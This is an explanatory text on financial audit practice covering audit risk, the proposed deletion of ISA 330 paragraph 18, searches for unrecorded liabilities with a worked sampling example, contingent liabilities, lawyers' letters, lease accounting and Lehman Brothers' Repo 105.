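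There are good reasons not to take the formula literally. Nobody can measure the inherent risk of missing payables as 20% rather than 40%, and auditors often use ratings such as "high" or "low" instead. ISCA describes audit risk only as "a function of" the other risks and gives no formula. The percentages also apply to one assertion at a time. If an auditor accepted a 5% risk on each of ten unrelated assertions, the chance of missing a material misstatement in at least one would be about 40%.

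The estimates can also be wrong for the same reason. An auditor who thinks well of the finance team may rate both the inherent risk and the control risk too low. If the auditor rates them at 50% and 20% when both are really 100%, the auditor will design tests with a detection risk of 50%. The actual audit risk is then 50%, ten times the target.

### Risks the auditor never identified

A more basic limitation is that the model works only for risks the auditor has thought of. Suppose the company's sales director agreed by email to give large customers a year-end rebate if they bought enough, but nobody told the finance department and the auditor never asked. If the chance of a material omission is 60%, and neither controls nor tests address it, the audit risk for the rebates is 60% × 100% × 100%, or 60%, even though the auditor's files might show 5% for every risk the auditor listed.

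Aiming for a lower audit risk would not help. If the auditors cut the target from 5% to 1%, they would test payables five times as stringently but still do nothing about the rebates.

This problem is especially serious for completeness, because the rebates have no ledger entry for an auditor to notice. The auditor will find them only by suspecting that they exist or by coming across them while looking for something else.

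### The stand-back review

Auditors who follow international standards have two safeguards against overlooking a risk. One is a *stand-back*, in which they reconsider their judgements late in the risk assessment.

Paragraph 36 of ISA 315 covers classes of transactions, account balances and disclosures that are material but that the auditor hasn't classified as significant. Investors would care about these items, but the auditor has found no particular risk in them. The note on executives' pay is a typical example. The auditor must evaluate whether not classifying each one as significant is still appropriate. Under paragraph 35, the auditor also checks whether the evidence is good enough to support the risk assessment as a whole, and does more work if it isn't.

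A stand-back takes little effort and may catch a hasty decision, because by February the team knows more about the company than it did when it made the list. But the team is reviewing its own work, and if nobody has told it about the rebates, looking at the list again won't reveal them.

Members of the board that writes the international auditing standards had mixed views from the start on whether auditors needed this stand-back review as well as the other safeguard, paragraph 18 of ISA 330, according to IAS Plus' *IAASB meeting highlights June 2018* (2018).

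### Paragraph 18

Under paragraph 18, the auditor must perform substantive procedures for every material class of transactions, account balance and disclosure, whatever the assessed risk, but can decide how much to do. This requirement covers the case in the last row of the table above, where the formula would let the auditor skip direct tests.

Suppose a company records $8 million in wages owed to staff at year-end, and the auditor sees no risk in the figure. Because $8 million is material, the auditor still has to test it directly, which can catch an omission that the risk assessment missed. For example, a team member comparing the figure with the January payroll might notice $2 million of bonuses that staff earned in December but nobody recorded.

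The protection is limited, particularly for omissions, because paragraph 18 applies to classes, balances and disclosures, not to each assertion about them. An auditor could meet the requirement by confirming that 20 recorded debts are real, which would test existence but not completeness. The team with the $8 million of wages found the bonuses only because it happened to compare the figure with a later record.

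Both safeguards also work best when the company has recorded something. An auditor reading the accounts will see wages and payables and can ask whether each needs more attention. If the company has never recorded a customer rebate, the accounts have no line for rebates. The rules don't prevent the auditor from considering them, but someone has to think of rebates without a line in the accounts as a prompt.

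### The narrower US rule

The PCAOB's AS 2301 has a narrower requirement. For every significant account or disclosure, the auditor must use substantive procedures to test each assertion that is relevant, even if control risk is low. An auditor of a US public company who has identified a risk of missing payables therefore has to test for them directly, however good the company's controls are.

AS 2301's requirement for testing completeness is stricter than paragraph 18 in one way, because the auditor can't substitute a test of existence. But the requirement depends on the risk assessment. If the auditor sees no reasonable possibility of a material misstatement in the $8 million of wages, and so doesn't treat the account as significant, AS 2301 doesn't require a direct test. In practice, that decision would be hard to defend for a balance this large.

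### The proposal to delete paragraph 18

In August 2026, the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), which writes the ISAs, proposed deleting paragraph 18 as part of a wider revision of three standards on audit evidence and testing (IAASB, 2026).

AUASB's *IAASB Proposed International Standards on Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (2026), a consultation paper from the Australian standard-setter, says the board's main reason is to reinforce the more robust risk assessment that the revised ISA 315 requires. Auditors who assess risk properly should put their effort where the risk is, but paragraph 18 makes them test items in which they have found no risk, which can encourage token tests. Earlier, when the IAASB consulted on ISA 315, the Institute of Public Accountants, an Australian professional body, had complained of a bias in auditing towards substantive procedures.

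The board would replace the rule with stronger requirements and guidance elsewhere. According to an AUASB staff paper from March 2026, the plan included a new requirement to document the stand-back in paragraph 36, and guidance on how that stand-back fits with the one in paragraph 35. The August draft also adds a stand-back to ISA 330, in which the auditor evaluates whether the evidence from testing is sufficient to respond to the assessed risks.

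The draft would also state explicitly that auditors can sometimes respond to a risk by testing controls alone. According to AUASB, they can do so only if the inherent risk is not towards the higher end of the spectrum, the risk is not a significant one, and the controls reduce it to an acceptably low level. The US rule does not allow testing controls alone for any relevant assertion.

| Situation | ISA 330 now | ISA 330 as proposed | AS 2301 |
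|---|---|---|---|
| Material item, no risk identified | Direct test required | No direct test required | No direct test required |
| Moderate risk identified, strong controls tested | Direct test required for the item, but not necessarily for the assertion at risk | Tests of controls may be enough | Direct test required for the assertion at risk |
| Significant risk identified | Direct test required | Tests of controls alone not allowed | Direct test required |

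While the board was still drafting, AUASB staff warned that the deletion "may be problematic" because risk assessments may be imperfect and controls can fail. They also pointed out that the PCAOB requires direct tests even when the auditor has assessed the risk as low. That contrast holds when good controls make the risk low, but it is weaker when the auditor has identified no risk at all, because the PCAOB wouldn't require a test then either.

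The Public Interest Oversight Board (PIOB, 2026), which supervises the IAASB, took no side. In April it noted that the IAASB had considered removing, keeping or modifying the paragraph, and encouraged the IAASB to explain its intentions openly and consider the views of regulators and others. Both the staff paper and the PIOB's comments predate the August draft.

New Zealand's standard-setter, XRB, lists possible burdens in *Audit evidence & Risk response* (2026), including the extra work of documenting why an auditor has performed no substantive procedures on a material item. It also expects more consistent and focused audits, and plans to adopt the final standards with limited local changes.

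The Australian staff's objection seems strong for omissions. An auditor who hasn't thought of December bonuses will sincerely document that wages carry no particular risk. The new stand-back in ISA 330 won't help, because it only covers whether the auditor has dealt with the *assessed* risks. That leaves the review in paragraph 36, which relies on the same judgement that missed the bonuses. Paragraph 18 is useful because it requires some testing even when that judgement is wrong.

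Still, deleting paragraph 18 might matter less for trade payables than for other items. Auditors generally recognise that supplier bills can go missing, so they should still consider whether payables are complete. The deletion would remove more protection for balances that look routine. The board could reduce that loss by requiring a direct test of completeness for every material liability, which would keep some protection against a poor risk assessment without making auditors test everything else.

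The consultation closes on December 15, 2026, according to the IAASB's *Strengthening the Risk-Based Audit Framework*. The board is also running a separate survey for investors, lenders and others who rely on audited statements. The PIOB expects the project to finish in 2027, and the board proposes that the new standards take effect at least 18 months after approval. For a company whose financial year starts in January, paragraph 18 would therefore remain in force until at least the audit of its 2028 accounts.

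## How auditors search for unrecorded liabilities

An auditor can't find missing supplier bills by checking entries in the ledger. Suppose the ledger lists 2,000 unpaid invoices but omits one from a roofer. If the auditor picks 100 entries at random, each listed invoice has a 5% chance of selection, but the roofer's has none. A larger sample wouldn't help, because the auditor would miss the roofer's invoice even after checking all 2,000 entries.

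Auditors call the risk of drawing an unrepresentative sample *sampling risk*, and it shrinks as the sample grows. *Nonsampling risk* covers everything else that can go wrong with a test, including choosing a test unsuited to its purpose. Searching the ledger for bills that were never entered in it is a nonsampling problem, so a bigger sample doesn't help. The PCAOB's *AS 2315*, the US standard on sampling, warns that auditors may test every transaction and still fail to detect a material misstatement.

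### Starting outside the ledger

The auditor has to start from a *reciprocal population*, a set of records that is separate from the ledger and would include an omitted item, and trace items from those records into the ledger. The PCAOB suggests looking for unrecorded purchases in later payments and for unrecorded sales in shipping documents. IAASA's *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 500* (2017), the Irish regulator's edition of the international standard on audit evidence, lists four possible sources for payables: later payments, unpaid invoices, suppliers' statements and delivery records not matched to an invoice.

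For each item, the auditor checks whether the company owed the money on December 31 and, if so, whether the payables at that date include the debt. A debt the company owed but didn't list is an unrecorded liability.

In December 2023, ACCA listed common faults from its recent reviews of audit work. One was that some auditors checked recorded supplier debts against invoices "instead of reviewing for what hasn't been recorded".

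The chance of finding a particular missing debt depends on three things:

**chance of finding it = chance it left a trace in the records × chance the auditor selects the trace × chance the auditor recognises it**

If those chances are 90%, 70% and 95%, the auditor has about a 60% chance of finding the debt. Nobody can measure them this precisely, but the formula shows why the choice of records comes first. If the auditor samples the ledger, the first chance is zero, so the chance of finding the debt is also zero.

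Auditors use several sets of records because each has different gaps. A McGraw Hill auditing textbook calls the process a "search for unrecorded liabilities".

### Payments after the year-end

A bill missing from December's books often shows up as a payment in January or February, because the supplier still expects to be paid. For each payment made since the year-end, the auditor checks the invoice and delivery note to find out when the company received the goods or services. If it received them by December 31, the debt should be in the year-end payables. The auditor would find the $600,000 owed to the roofer this way if the company paid him in January.

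The date on an invoice doesn't reliably show which year the expense belongs to. The roofer might finish on December 12 and date his bill January 10. Some bills also cover both years. If the company pays $90,000 in February for electricity used evenly from November through January, about $60,000 belongs in the old year's accounts.

When a company has poor records, ISCA (2013) advises auditors to look through its bank statements, including electronic payments, as well as its payment vouchers, which are the company's own paperwork for each payment. A payment will still be on the bank statement even if the company has lost the voucher.

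This test misses any bill the company hasn't paid by the time the auditor stops looking. It also misses debts the company settles without paying, for example by offsetting them against money the supplier owes it.

### Unpaid invoices and unmatched deliveries

To find debts that the company hasn't paid yet, the auditor looks through its file of unpaid invoices and the invoices that clerks have entered since year-end. A bill for December repairs might be waiting for a manager's approval, or a clerk might have entered it as a January cost. The company might be disputing another bill and not plan to pay it soon. The auditor can find all of these in this search, but not an invoice that the supplier hasn't sent or that a manager has left in a drawer.

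Delivery records can help when there is no invoice. When steel arrives, the warehouse fills in a *receiving report* with the date and quantity. The auditor checks the ledger for an invoice matching each report from the last weeks of December. If an invoice is missing, the company should have recorded an estimate of what it owes. An auditor who attends the year-end stock count can write down the number of the last receiving report, which makes it harder for someone to later move a December delivery into January.

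Receiving reports won't reveal debts for services, such as the roof repair, or for goods that a supplier sent straight to the company's customer.

### Supplier statements and confirmations

Many suppliers send their customers a monthly statement of what they owe. The auditor compares the statement with the supplier's balance in the company's ledger and explains any difference. Suppose a steel supplier's December statement shows $84,000 and the ledger shows $51,000. Of the $33,000 difference, $20,000 is a payment that the company sent on December 30 and the supplier received in January. The other $13,000 is an invoice that nobody entered in the ledger.

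Statements from after the year-end are also useful, as ISCA suggests, because a supplier may not bill a December delivery until January. But not every supplier sends statements, and the company may have lost some it received.

The auditor can also write to suppliers directly. McGraw Hill's *key terms* rates their replies, called *confirmations*, as high-quality evidence because someone outside the company creates them and sends them straight to the auditor.

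Sources differ on whether confirmations help with completeness. The PCAOB's *AS 2310* gives accounts payable and debt as examples of where they can. A Malaysian polytechnic text, *Audit Of Financial Statement Components*, teaches that confirming payables provides evidence of existence, obligations and valuation, but not completeness.

Whether writing to suppliers uncovers unrecorded debts depends largely on which suppliers the auditor chooses. If the auditor writes to those with the largest recorded balances, most of the replies will confirm debts already on the company's books. It is often better to write to suppliers that did a lot of business with the company but have small or zero balances. A supplier that sells the company $200,000 of packaging a month and gives it 30 days to pay would normally be owed about $200,000, so a zero balance is suspicious. *Payables*, a set of exam notes from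 aCOWtancy, tells students to "definitely choose nil and negative balances" when testing payables.

The wording of the request also matters. If the auditor asks the packaging supplier to agree that the company owes it nothing, a busy clerk might sign without checking. If the auditor asks how much the company owes, the clerk has to look up the figure.

Some suppliers won't reply, and others have mistakes in their own books. The auditor also needs to know that a supplier exists before writing to it. If the company had never used the roofer before and nobody recorded his invoice, he would not be on its list of suppliers, even among those with a zero balance.

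### Bank confirmations and board minutes

Loans are often larger than supplier bills and leave different records, so the auditor writes to each of the company's banks to ask about its accounts, loans, overdrafts and guarantees. The reply might reveal a loan missing from the ledger or an account the finance department had forgotten.

However, a bank can report only its own dealings with the company, and the auditor usually gets the list of banks from the company. Private lenders won't be on that list. ACCA's reviewers found auditors who had no letters from the banks and did nothing else to check that the bank balances were complete. The reviewers suggested watching the client log in to online banking, in case it showed an account the auditor didn't know about. This is quick and sensible, but it covers only banks that the auditor knows the company uses.

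Board minutes can also point to debts that nobody has billed for, such as executives' bonuses or the cost of a lawsuit. The auditor reads the minutes for the year and for the months since, then checks whether each commitment created a debt by December 31. Directors usually approve the last meeting's minutes at the next meeting, which helps the auditor notice a missing set. But the minutes won't mention a repair the factory manager arranged by phone.

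### Comparing expenses with expectations

Some debts, called *accrued liabilities*, build up gradually. McGraw Hill lists interest, taxes, rent, salaries and pensions as examples, and notes that they generally have no invoice or statement. An auditor who looked only for invoices would miss them.

The auditor can instead work out what the expense should have been. If a company borrowed $5 million all year at 6%, its interest cost should be $300,000. If the ledger shows $225,000, the company has probably left out the last three months of interest, and it may owe $75,000 that isn't in its payables.

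The same calculation can point to an unrecorded loan. If the ledger shows $420,000 of interest on the same $5 million, the extra $120,000 would be a year's interest at 6% on another $2 million. It might instead reflect a fee or a higher rate, so the auditor has to find out what the company paid and to whom.

The McGraw Hill textbook shows a simpler check on a fictional clothing company's property tax. The company owed €22,333 at the start of the year, added €235,245 in monthly charges and paid €233,911, so it should owe €23,667 at the end. The auditor traces the payments to tax bills and judges whether the amount owed is reasonable.

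Comparisons like these work best for steady costs. Repair costs might be $200,000 one year and $900,000 the next, so a missing $600,000 bill might not stand out. The expected figure can also contain the same error as the actual one. If the company records its December electricity bill in January every year, each year still contains twelve bills, so comparing one year with the next won't reveal that the December bill is missing from year-end payables.

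### A worked example

A wholesaler's financial year ends on December 31. The auditor sets materiality for the financial statements as a whole at £350,000 but tests to a lower level of £250,000, called *performance materiality*, to leave a margin for undetected errors.

By February 28, when testing ends, the wholesaler has paid out £6.0 million. The auditor examines all 60 payments above £25,000, totalling £4.2 million. Three of them, worth £310,000 together, were for goods that arrived in December but aren't in the year-end payables.

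The auditor asks the wholesaler to record all three debts. If the wholesaler counted the goods in its December stock or had already sold them, its profit is £310,000 too high. If it left the goods out of its stock as well, its profit is right, but its debts and assets are both £310,000 too low. Either error could matter to a bank that lends to the wholesaler.

The auditor also needs to know why the debts were missing. Perhaps the warehouse was short of staff over Christmas and sent its last delivery notes to the accounts department two weeks late. The £310,000 already exceeds performance materiality, so if the auditor had rated the risk of missing payables as low, they have to revise that rating. Under AS 2315, the auditor should also consider changing the other tests that relied on the rating.

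That leaves £1.8 million of smaller payments. The auditor found £310,000 missing from the £4.2 million tested, or 7.4%, but should not apply that rate to the £1.8 million to estimate that another £133,000 is missing. The auditor chose the first 60 payments for their size, so they may not be typical. Small orders might have fewer controls, or small suppliers might bill more promptly. Both the PCAOB and IAASA bar auditors from projecting the results for items chosen this way to the rest of the population.

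The auditor therefore takes a random sample of the smaller payments. If there are 600, the auditor might examine 60 and find £9,000 of unrecorded December goods. Because the sample is a tenth of the payments, the estimate for all 600 is £90,000.

| Payments | How the auditor tests them | Unrecorded debts found | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 above £25,000, worth £4.2 million | Examines all of them | £310,000 | £310,000 |
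| 600 of £25,000 or less, worth £1.8 million | Examines a random 60 | £9,000 | £90,000 |
| All 660, worth £6.0 million | | £319,000 | £400,000 |

If the wholesaler records the £319,000 that the auditor found, an estimated £81,000 is still missing. That is well below £250,000, so the auditor can probably accept the payables if the other tests find nothing serious.

Suppose the wholesaler refuses, arguing that £310,000 is below overall materiality of £350,000. The auditor should include the estimate for the smaller payments, which brings the total to £400,000. The auditor would then have good reason to treat the payables as materially misstated, and might have to give a qualified or adverse opinion.

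A different sample could also have changed the decision. If the auditor had found £24,000 of missing debts among the 60 smaller payments, the estimate would have been £240,000. This is below the £250,000 limit, but the PCAOB warns that when an estimate is close to the limit, the risk that the true figure exceeds it may be unacceptably high. The auditor would need to do more testing or ask the wholesaler to go through the remaining payments itself.

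Suppose the sample also includes a £20,000 payment for which nobody can find an invoice. Under AS 2315, the auditor considers the effect of treating that payment as an error. The sample would then contain £29,000 of errors, and the estimate would be £290,000. Because this would change the conclusion, the auditor should look for other evidence, for example by asking the supplier what it delivered and when.

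### Two debts that escape

Suppose another supplier delivered £280,000 of goods on December 20 and gave the wholesaler 90 days to pay. The payment is due on March 20, so it isn't part of the £6.0 million. The auditor could examine all 660 payments and still not find the debt.

With one of the other tests, the auditor might find the invoice in the unpaid file, or find a receiving report with no matching invoice. But neither test will help if the invoice is sitting in someone's inbox and the supplier delivered straight to the wholesaler's customer. The auditor would then have to rely on a supplier statement or a confirmation.

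The auditor could also search for longer. McGraw Hill defines the *subsequent period* as the time from the balance sheet date to the date of the auditor's report. An auditor who signs the report on March 25 could check the bank statements one last time that morning and might find a £280,000 payment made on March 20. But with 120 days to pay, the wholesaler wouldn't have paid by March 25 either.

The wholesaler has also borrowed £2 million from a private lender, and nobody has told the auditor. The first interest payment isn't due until July, so the wholesaler has paid nothing on the loan yet. A loan doesn't involve a delivery or a supplier's invoice either. The auditor writes to the company's banks, but they don't know about the loan.

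If the £2 million went into an account the auditor knows about, the auditor might notice the receipt and ask where it came from. The minutes might also show that the directors approved the loan. But if they don't, and the money went into an account the auditor doesn't know about, none of these tests will reveal the loan, even though it is eight times performance materiality and the auditor does every test competently. Such an omission is usually deliberate, although a manager at a distant branch might have failed to tell head office about the loan.

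### Checking that the payments list is complete

The auditor in the example selected from a list of payments worth £6.0 million, which the wholesaler's own software produced. If the list left out some payments, the auditor could not have selected them, and the test would have missed any unrecorded debts they settled. The list would then be incomplete, which is the same problem the auditor was using it to find in the ledger.

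The auditor must therefore test the list as well. Under paragraph .10 of AS 1105, an auditor who uses information the company produced has to test either its accuracy and completeness or the company's controls over them. The auditor also has to consider whether the information is precise and detailed enough, since a list of only weekly totals would be no use for finding individual bills.

Lists can be incomplete for ordinary reasons. An employee might run the report on February 20 instead of February 28, include only suppliers already in the system, or leave out payments in euros. The auditor can catch many of these mistakes with the bank statements. Suppose the wholesaler had £1.3 million in the bank on January 1, received £5.7 million over the next two months and had £1.0 million left on February 28. It must have paid out £6.0 million:

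£1.3 million + £5.7 million − £1.0 million = £6.0 million

If the list came to £5.8 million, the auditor would know that £200,000 of payments was missing and could find them by comparing the list with the statements line by line. Checking that the payments on the list are numbered consecutively would give weaker evidence, since software can number an incomplete set of payments that way too. For the same reason, ACCA criticises auditors who test sales by checking invoice numbers, which it describes as "effectively confirming that the accounting system can count".

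The bank reconciliation covers only the accounts the auditor knows about. To check that this list is complete, the auditor needs another source, such as the banks' replies or transfers to an unfamiliar account. Each check depends on some other list, and the auditor eventually has to stop. The best place to stop is a record that an outsider created and sent directly to the auditor, because the company's staff had no opportunity to lose or change it.

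### Testing every payment with software

Auditors increasingly use software to analyse a whole population of transactions instead of a sample. In the example, the software could compare all 660 payments with delivery dates and the year-end payables, and flag every payment for goods delivered in December but not recorded in those payables. The auditor would no longer need to estimate how much was missing among the smaller payments.

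This would raise only the chance that the auditor selects the trace. In the earlier formula, that chance would go from 70% to 100%, and the overall chance of finding the debt from about 60% to 86%. The remaining 14% chance of missing it comes from debts that left no trace in the payments and from traces that the auditor or the software misread. The search would still miss the £280,000 delivery and the £2 million loan.

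The PCAOB reported in *Amendments Related to Aspects of Designing and Performing Audit Procedures* (2024) that its staff had mostly seen auditors use this kind of analysis to test revenue and related receivables, inventory, journal entries, expected credit losses and investments; it did not list payables.

For companies with a calendar year, the amendments first affect audits of the 2026 accounts, which auditors will mostly finish in early 2027.

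One change concerns the items that auditors flag for investigation, which can number in the hundreds when software examines a whole account. The auditor must determine whether the items, individually or together, point to misstatements or to weaknesses in the company's controls. The PCAOB allows auditors to group items where that makes sense. For example, an auditor could group forty late bills from one warehouse because they might have a single cause, but would need to look at unrelated bills separately.

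The amendments also require an auditor who tests only specific items, such as payments above £25,000, to consider whether there is a reasonable possibility of a material misstatement in the rest and, if so, to test for it. The PCAOB describes this as a reminder of an existing duty, but it would still be useful to an auditor tempted to stop after finding the wholesaler's £310,000.

Auditors who use one procedure for several purposes must now achieve each purpose. The PCAOB gives the example of software that matches approved purchase orders with invoices and payments, which could help identify risks and also test whether expenses and debts are genuine. To test completeness as well, the auditor would have to look for orders without invoices and find out whether the goods had arrived.

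The new paragraph .10A of AS 1105 covers electronic information that a company received from outsiders and gave to the auditor, such as a PDF of a bank statement. The auditor must understand where the information came from and how the company handled it, and must test either whether the company changed it or the controls over it. Changing the date format is probably harmless, but deleting lines is not. If someone deleted three payments from a bank statement, the auditor could find them by comparing the statement with a copy obtained directly from the bank.

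In July 2025, before this paragraph took effect, the Center for Audit Quality, which represents US audit firms, wrote to the PCAOB that its members still had unanswered questions and that some were concerned about their ability to comply (CAQ, 2025). The PCAOB has since issued a policy statement on implementing the paragraph, and its staff published examples in October 2025.

The PCAOB did not require auditors to use the software. A commissioner said in the SEC's *Statement in Support of Technology-Assisted Analysis Amendments* that auditors' duty to obtain enough appropriate evidence "remains unchanged" whether or not they use it.

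Some commenters asked the PCAOB whether an auditor could stop if software checked a whole population and flagged nothing, but it declined to give a general answer. It said that an auditor who uses the company's own data to match invoiced quantities with shipped quantities may also need to examine a sample of records from outsiders, such as customers' orders and payments. The PCAOB's Investor Advisory Group had worried that auditors might rely too heavily on information that companies produce. That concern seems especially serious for completeness, because a delivery that nobody entered is missing from the company's data, even if the auditor analyses all of it.

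## What the accounting rules allow companies to leave out

An auditor who finds a missing supplier bill can ask the company to record it, because the accounting rules clearly treat it as a debt. The rules allow a company to leave some other obligations, including some very large ones, off its balance sheet or out of its financial statements altogether, and its completeness assertion will still be true.

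### Lawsuits

A lawsuit is the standard example of a *contingent liability*, a possible obligation whose existence or amount depends on a future event. Suppose the passer-by injured by a falling tile during the roof repair sues the company. Its lawyers estimate that losing would cost $2 million to $6 million, with no amount in that range more likely than another.

The US rules are in ASC 450, which began as a 1975 standard from the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), the body that writes US GAAP. They class a possible loss as *probable* if it is likely, *remote* if the chance is slight, and *reasonably possible* if it falls in between. A company records a probable loss if it can reasonably estimate the amount. It describes a reasonably possible loss in the notes to the accounts and can generally leave out a remote one.

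The international standard, IAS 37, has a similar structure but a lower threshold for recording a loss. It defines "probable" as more likely than not, meaning anything above 50%. ASC 450 gives no percentage, but US accountants usually take "likely" to mean well above 50%, often 70% or more. When there is a range of possible losses and no amount in it is more likely than another, a US company records the lowest amount, while a company using IFRS records the midpoint.

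| Chance of losing the lawsuit | US GAAP | IFRS |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | Record $2 million and disclose the possible further loss | Record $4 million |
| 60% | Record nothing, but describe the lawsuit in the notes | Record $4 million |
| 30% | Record nothing, but describe the lawsuit in the notes | Record nothing, but describe the lawsuit in the notes |
| 2% | No mention needed | No mention needed |

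At 60%, the company's debts are $4 million higher under IFRS than under US GAAP, and both sets of accounts are complete.

The thresholds generally apply to each lawsuit separately unless the claims are similar. Suppose a company faces ten unrelated lawsuits and has a 40% chance of losing each one. Its chance of winning all ten is 0.6%, so it will almost certainly have to pay somebody. Under either framework it still records nothing, and investors have to work out the overall risk from the notes.

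There are good reasons not to record every possible loss. The balance sheet would fill up with debts that companies would probably never pay, and an opponent in court might present a recorded amount as an admission. In extremely rare cases, IAS 37 lets a company withhold details if publishing them would seriously damage its position in a dispute. The company must still describe the general nature of the dispute and say that it has withheld details.

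### Claims that nobody has made yet

US companies have more freedom to leave out unasserted claims, which management also has to address in its representation letter. When the potential claimant has shown no sign of knowing about a claim, the company has to disclose it only if someone will probably bring it and there is a reasonable possibility that the company would lose.

Suppose an engineer discovers that the company's best-selling pump uses a valve that a rival has patented. The rival doesn't know. The company puts the chance of a lawsuit at 50% and the chance of losing if sued at 90%, so there is a 45% chance that it will have to pay. If the rival had already sued and the company had a 45% chance of losing, the company would have to tell investors. But because the rival hasn't sued, the company only has to tell them if a lawsuit is "probable", and a 50% chance doesn't meet that standard.

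Under this rule, keeping the infringement secret makes a lawsuit less likely and so weakens the duty to disclose it. IAS 37 has no separate test for unasserted claims, so a company using IFRS would probably have to disclose a 45% risk.

### Lawyers' letters

Auditors are not lawyers, so they need help judging what management tells them about legal claims. Under the PCAOB's *AS 2505*, the auditor has management write to the company's lawyers and ask them to reply to the auditor.

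In the letter, the lawyer comments on management's list of lawsuits that someone has filed or threatened, and either names any that are missing or confirms that the list is complete. She comments on an unasserted claim only if management has listed it and she disagrees with how management has described or assessed it. If management leaves the pump off the list, the lawyer won't mention it to the auditor, even if she wrote the memo warning that the valve infringes the patent.

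This arrangement dates from December 1975, when the American Bar Association (ABA) adopted a policy on how lawyers should answer auditors. The auditing profession issued a matching standard soon after. The ABA was mainly concerned about confidentiality. What a client tells its lawyer is normally protected from opponents in court, but the client can lose that protection by sharing the information with an outsider such as an auditor. The ABA argued that if lawyers had to answer general questions about possible claims, managers would stop consulting them about problems.

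That argument seems reasonable, since a manager who never asks a lawyer about the valve may never find out that it infringes a patent. But accepting it makes the lawyer's letter much less useful to the auditor. The letter is supposed to corroborate what management has said, but it covers only the unasserted claims that management chooses to list. The auditor can't solve this by asking the lawyer about every possible claim on which the client has taken advice, because the ABA considers that request inappropriate. Under the PCAOB's *AI 17*, which interprets AS 2505, the auditor also doesn't have to examine documents that the client identifies as privileged.

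The lawyer does give the auditor one general assurance, that she will tell the client whenever she concludes that it should disclose a possible claim or consider disclosing it. But she doesn't reveal whether she has given that advice about the pump. If the client ignores her, professional rules may require her to resign, and her resignation may be the only sign of the problem that the auditor sees. Under AS 2505, an auditor who learns that a lawyer has left should consider asking why.

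Lawyers are cautious even about lawsuits that everyone knows about. *The ABA Statement on Audit Responses* (2020) explains that they assess the likely outcome only when losing is "probable" or "remote". The ABA defines both words so strictly that most cases fall in between. It also wants lawyers to estimate the size of a loss only if the estimate is very unlikely to be wrong. Auditors therefore have to interpret careful phrases. The PCAOB accepts "We believe the company will be able to defend this action successfully" as meaning that a loss is remote, but regards "a substantial chance of prevailing" as unclear.

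If management hasn't consulted a lawyer, the auditor has nobody to write to and normally relies on the company's own documents and management's signed statement that it knows of no claims.

### Leases before and after 2019

The rules also change, so a company can leave an obligation off its balance sheet one year and have to include it the next. Suppose a retailer rents a shop for ten years at $1 million a year and can't cancel. Under the old international standard, IAS 17, if the lease was economically similar to buying the shop, it was a *finance lease*, and the retailer recorded both an asset and a debt. Otherwise it was an *operating lease*, and the retailer recorded each year's rent as an expense and mentioned the rent for the remaining years only in the notes.

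IFRS 16 replaced IAS 17 on January 1, 2019, and removed this distinction for tenants. The retailer now records the present value of the rent it can't avoid as a debt. At 5% interest, ten annual payments of $1 million have a present value of about $7.7 million, which the balance sheet used to leave out. The FASB also brought operating leases onto US balance sheets.

When it issued the new standard, the IASB (2016) estimated that listed companies using IFRS or US GAAP had about $3.3 trillion of lease commitments, and that more than 85% of this was off their balance sheets. In its sample of 30,000 companies, more than 14,000 disclosed off-balance-sheet leases in their 2014 annual reports, with future payments totaling $2.9 trillion. That total is undiscounted, so the debts the companies would eventually record were smaller, just as the retailer records $7.7 million instead of $10 million.

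The IASB's *IFRS 16 Leases Effects Analysis* (2016) cites a 2005 SEC estimate that US public companies alone might have $1.25 trillion of leases off their balance sheets. Companies disclosed these leases in the notes, so investors could make their own adjustments, but the IASB found that investors often overestimated the debts. Other investors may not have adjusted at all. An article published by IFAC describes retail chains that went bankrupt in the financial crisis with "deceptively lean balance sheets" and lease obligations up to 66 times their reported debt.

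In 2018, an auditor who insisted that the retailer record its operating lease as a debt would normally have been asking it to break the accounting rules. The rules had changed by 2019, so an auditor who let the retailer leave out the same lease that year could have missed a material misstatement.

Under the new boundary, companies still don't have to record leases of 12 months or less, leases of low-value items such as personal computers, or contracts for services. If the retailer also signs a ten-year contract to have the shop cleaned for $200,000 a year, the $2 million it has promised the cleaners generally stays off the balance sheet, even if that contract is as hard to cancel as the lease.

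### Lehman Brothers and Repo 105

A company that knows where a reporting requirement ends can design transactions to fall just outside it. Lehman Brothers, the US investment bank that collapsed in September 2008, did this with its short-term borrowing.

Banks often borrow through *repos*. A bank hands over bonds, receives cash and agrees to buy the bonds back a few days later at a slightly higher price. This is in effect a loan secured by the bonds, so accountants normally keep the bonds on the bank's balance sheet and record a debt. But a US rule called FAS 140 treated some transfers as sales. In transactions it called Repo 105, Lehman handed over at least $105 of bonds for every $100 of cash, more than in an ordinary repo, and argued that the extra security made the transaction a sale.

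Lehman then used the cash to repay other debts, which made the bank look smaller and safer. Suppose a bank has $160 billion of assets and $10 billion of shareholders' money, so its *leverage*, the ratio of the two, is 16. If it raises $20 billion through Repo 105 just before the quarter ends and repays $20 billion of debt, it reports leverage of 14. A week or so later it borrows again and buys back the bonds, and its leverage returns to 16.

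The bankruptcy examiner's report put the amounts at about $39 billion, $49 billion and $50 billion at the end of three successive quarters, according to Knowledge at Wharton, a business school publication. The table shows how these amounts affected Lehman's *net leverage*, a version of the ratio that excludes certain assets.

| Quarter | Removed through Repo 105 | Net leverage reported | Net leverage without Repo 105 |
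|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth quarter of 2007 | $38.6 billion | 16.1 | 17.8 |
| First quarter of 2008 | $49.1 billion | 15.4 | 17.3 |
| Second quarter of 2008 | $50.4 billion | 12.1 | 13.9 |

Lehman's auditor, Ernst & Young, wrote in its working papers that a 0.1 change in net leverage was usually material. Repo 105 changed it by at least 1.7 each time. Repo 105 also cost more than an ordinary repo. Lehman could not find a US law firm willing to confirm that the transfers were true sales, so it relied on an opinion under English law and sent its American bonds through London.

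The examiner didn't decide whether Lehman had followed FAS 140. He concluded that a court could find the accounts materially misleading either way, because Lehman never disclosed the practice or its obligation to repay the cash. The notes to Lehman's accounts also described its repos as borrowings, which was untrue of the repos in question. So the case involved a false statement as well as an omission that the rules may have allowed. In 2011 the FASB removed the part of the rule that Lehman had used.

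### The duty to judge fair presentation

An auditor's opinion also covers whether the accounts are fair, so the auditor may have grounds to object to a misleading omission even if no specific rule forbids it.

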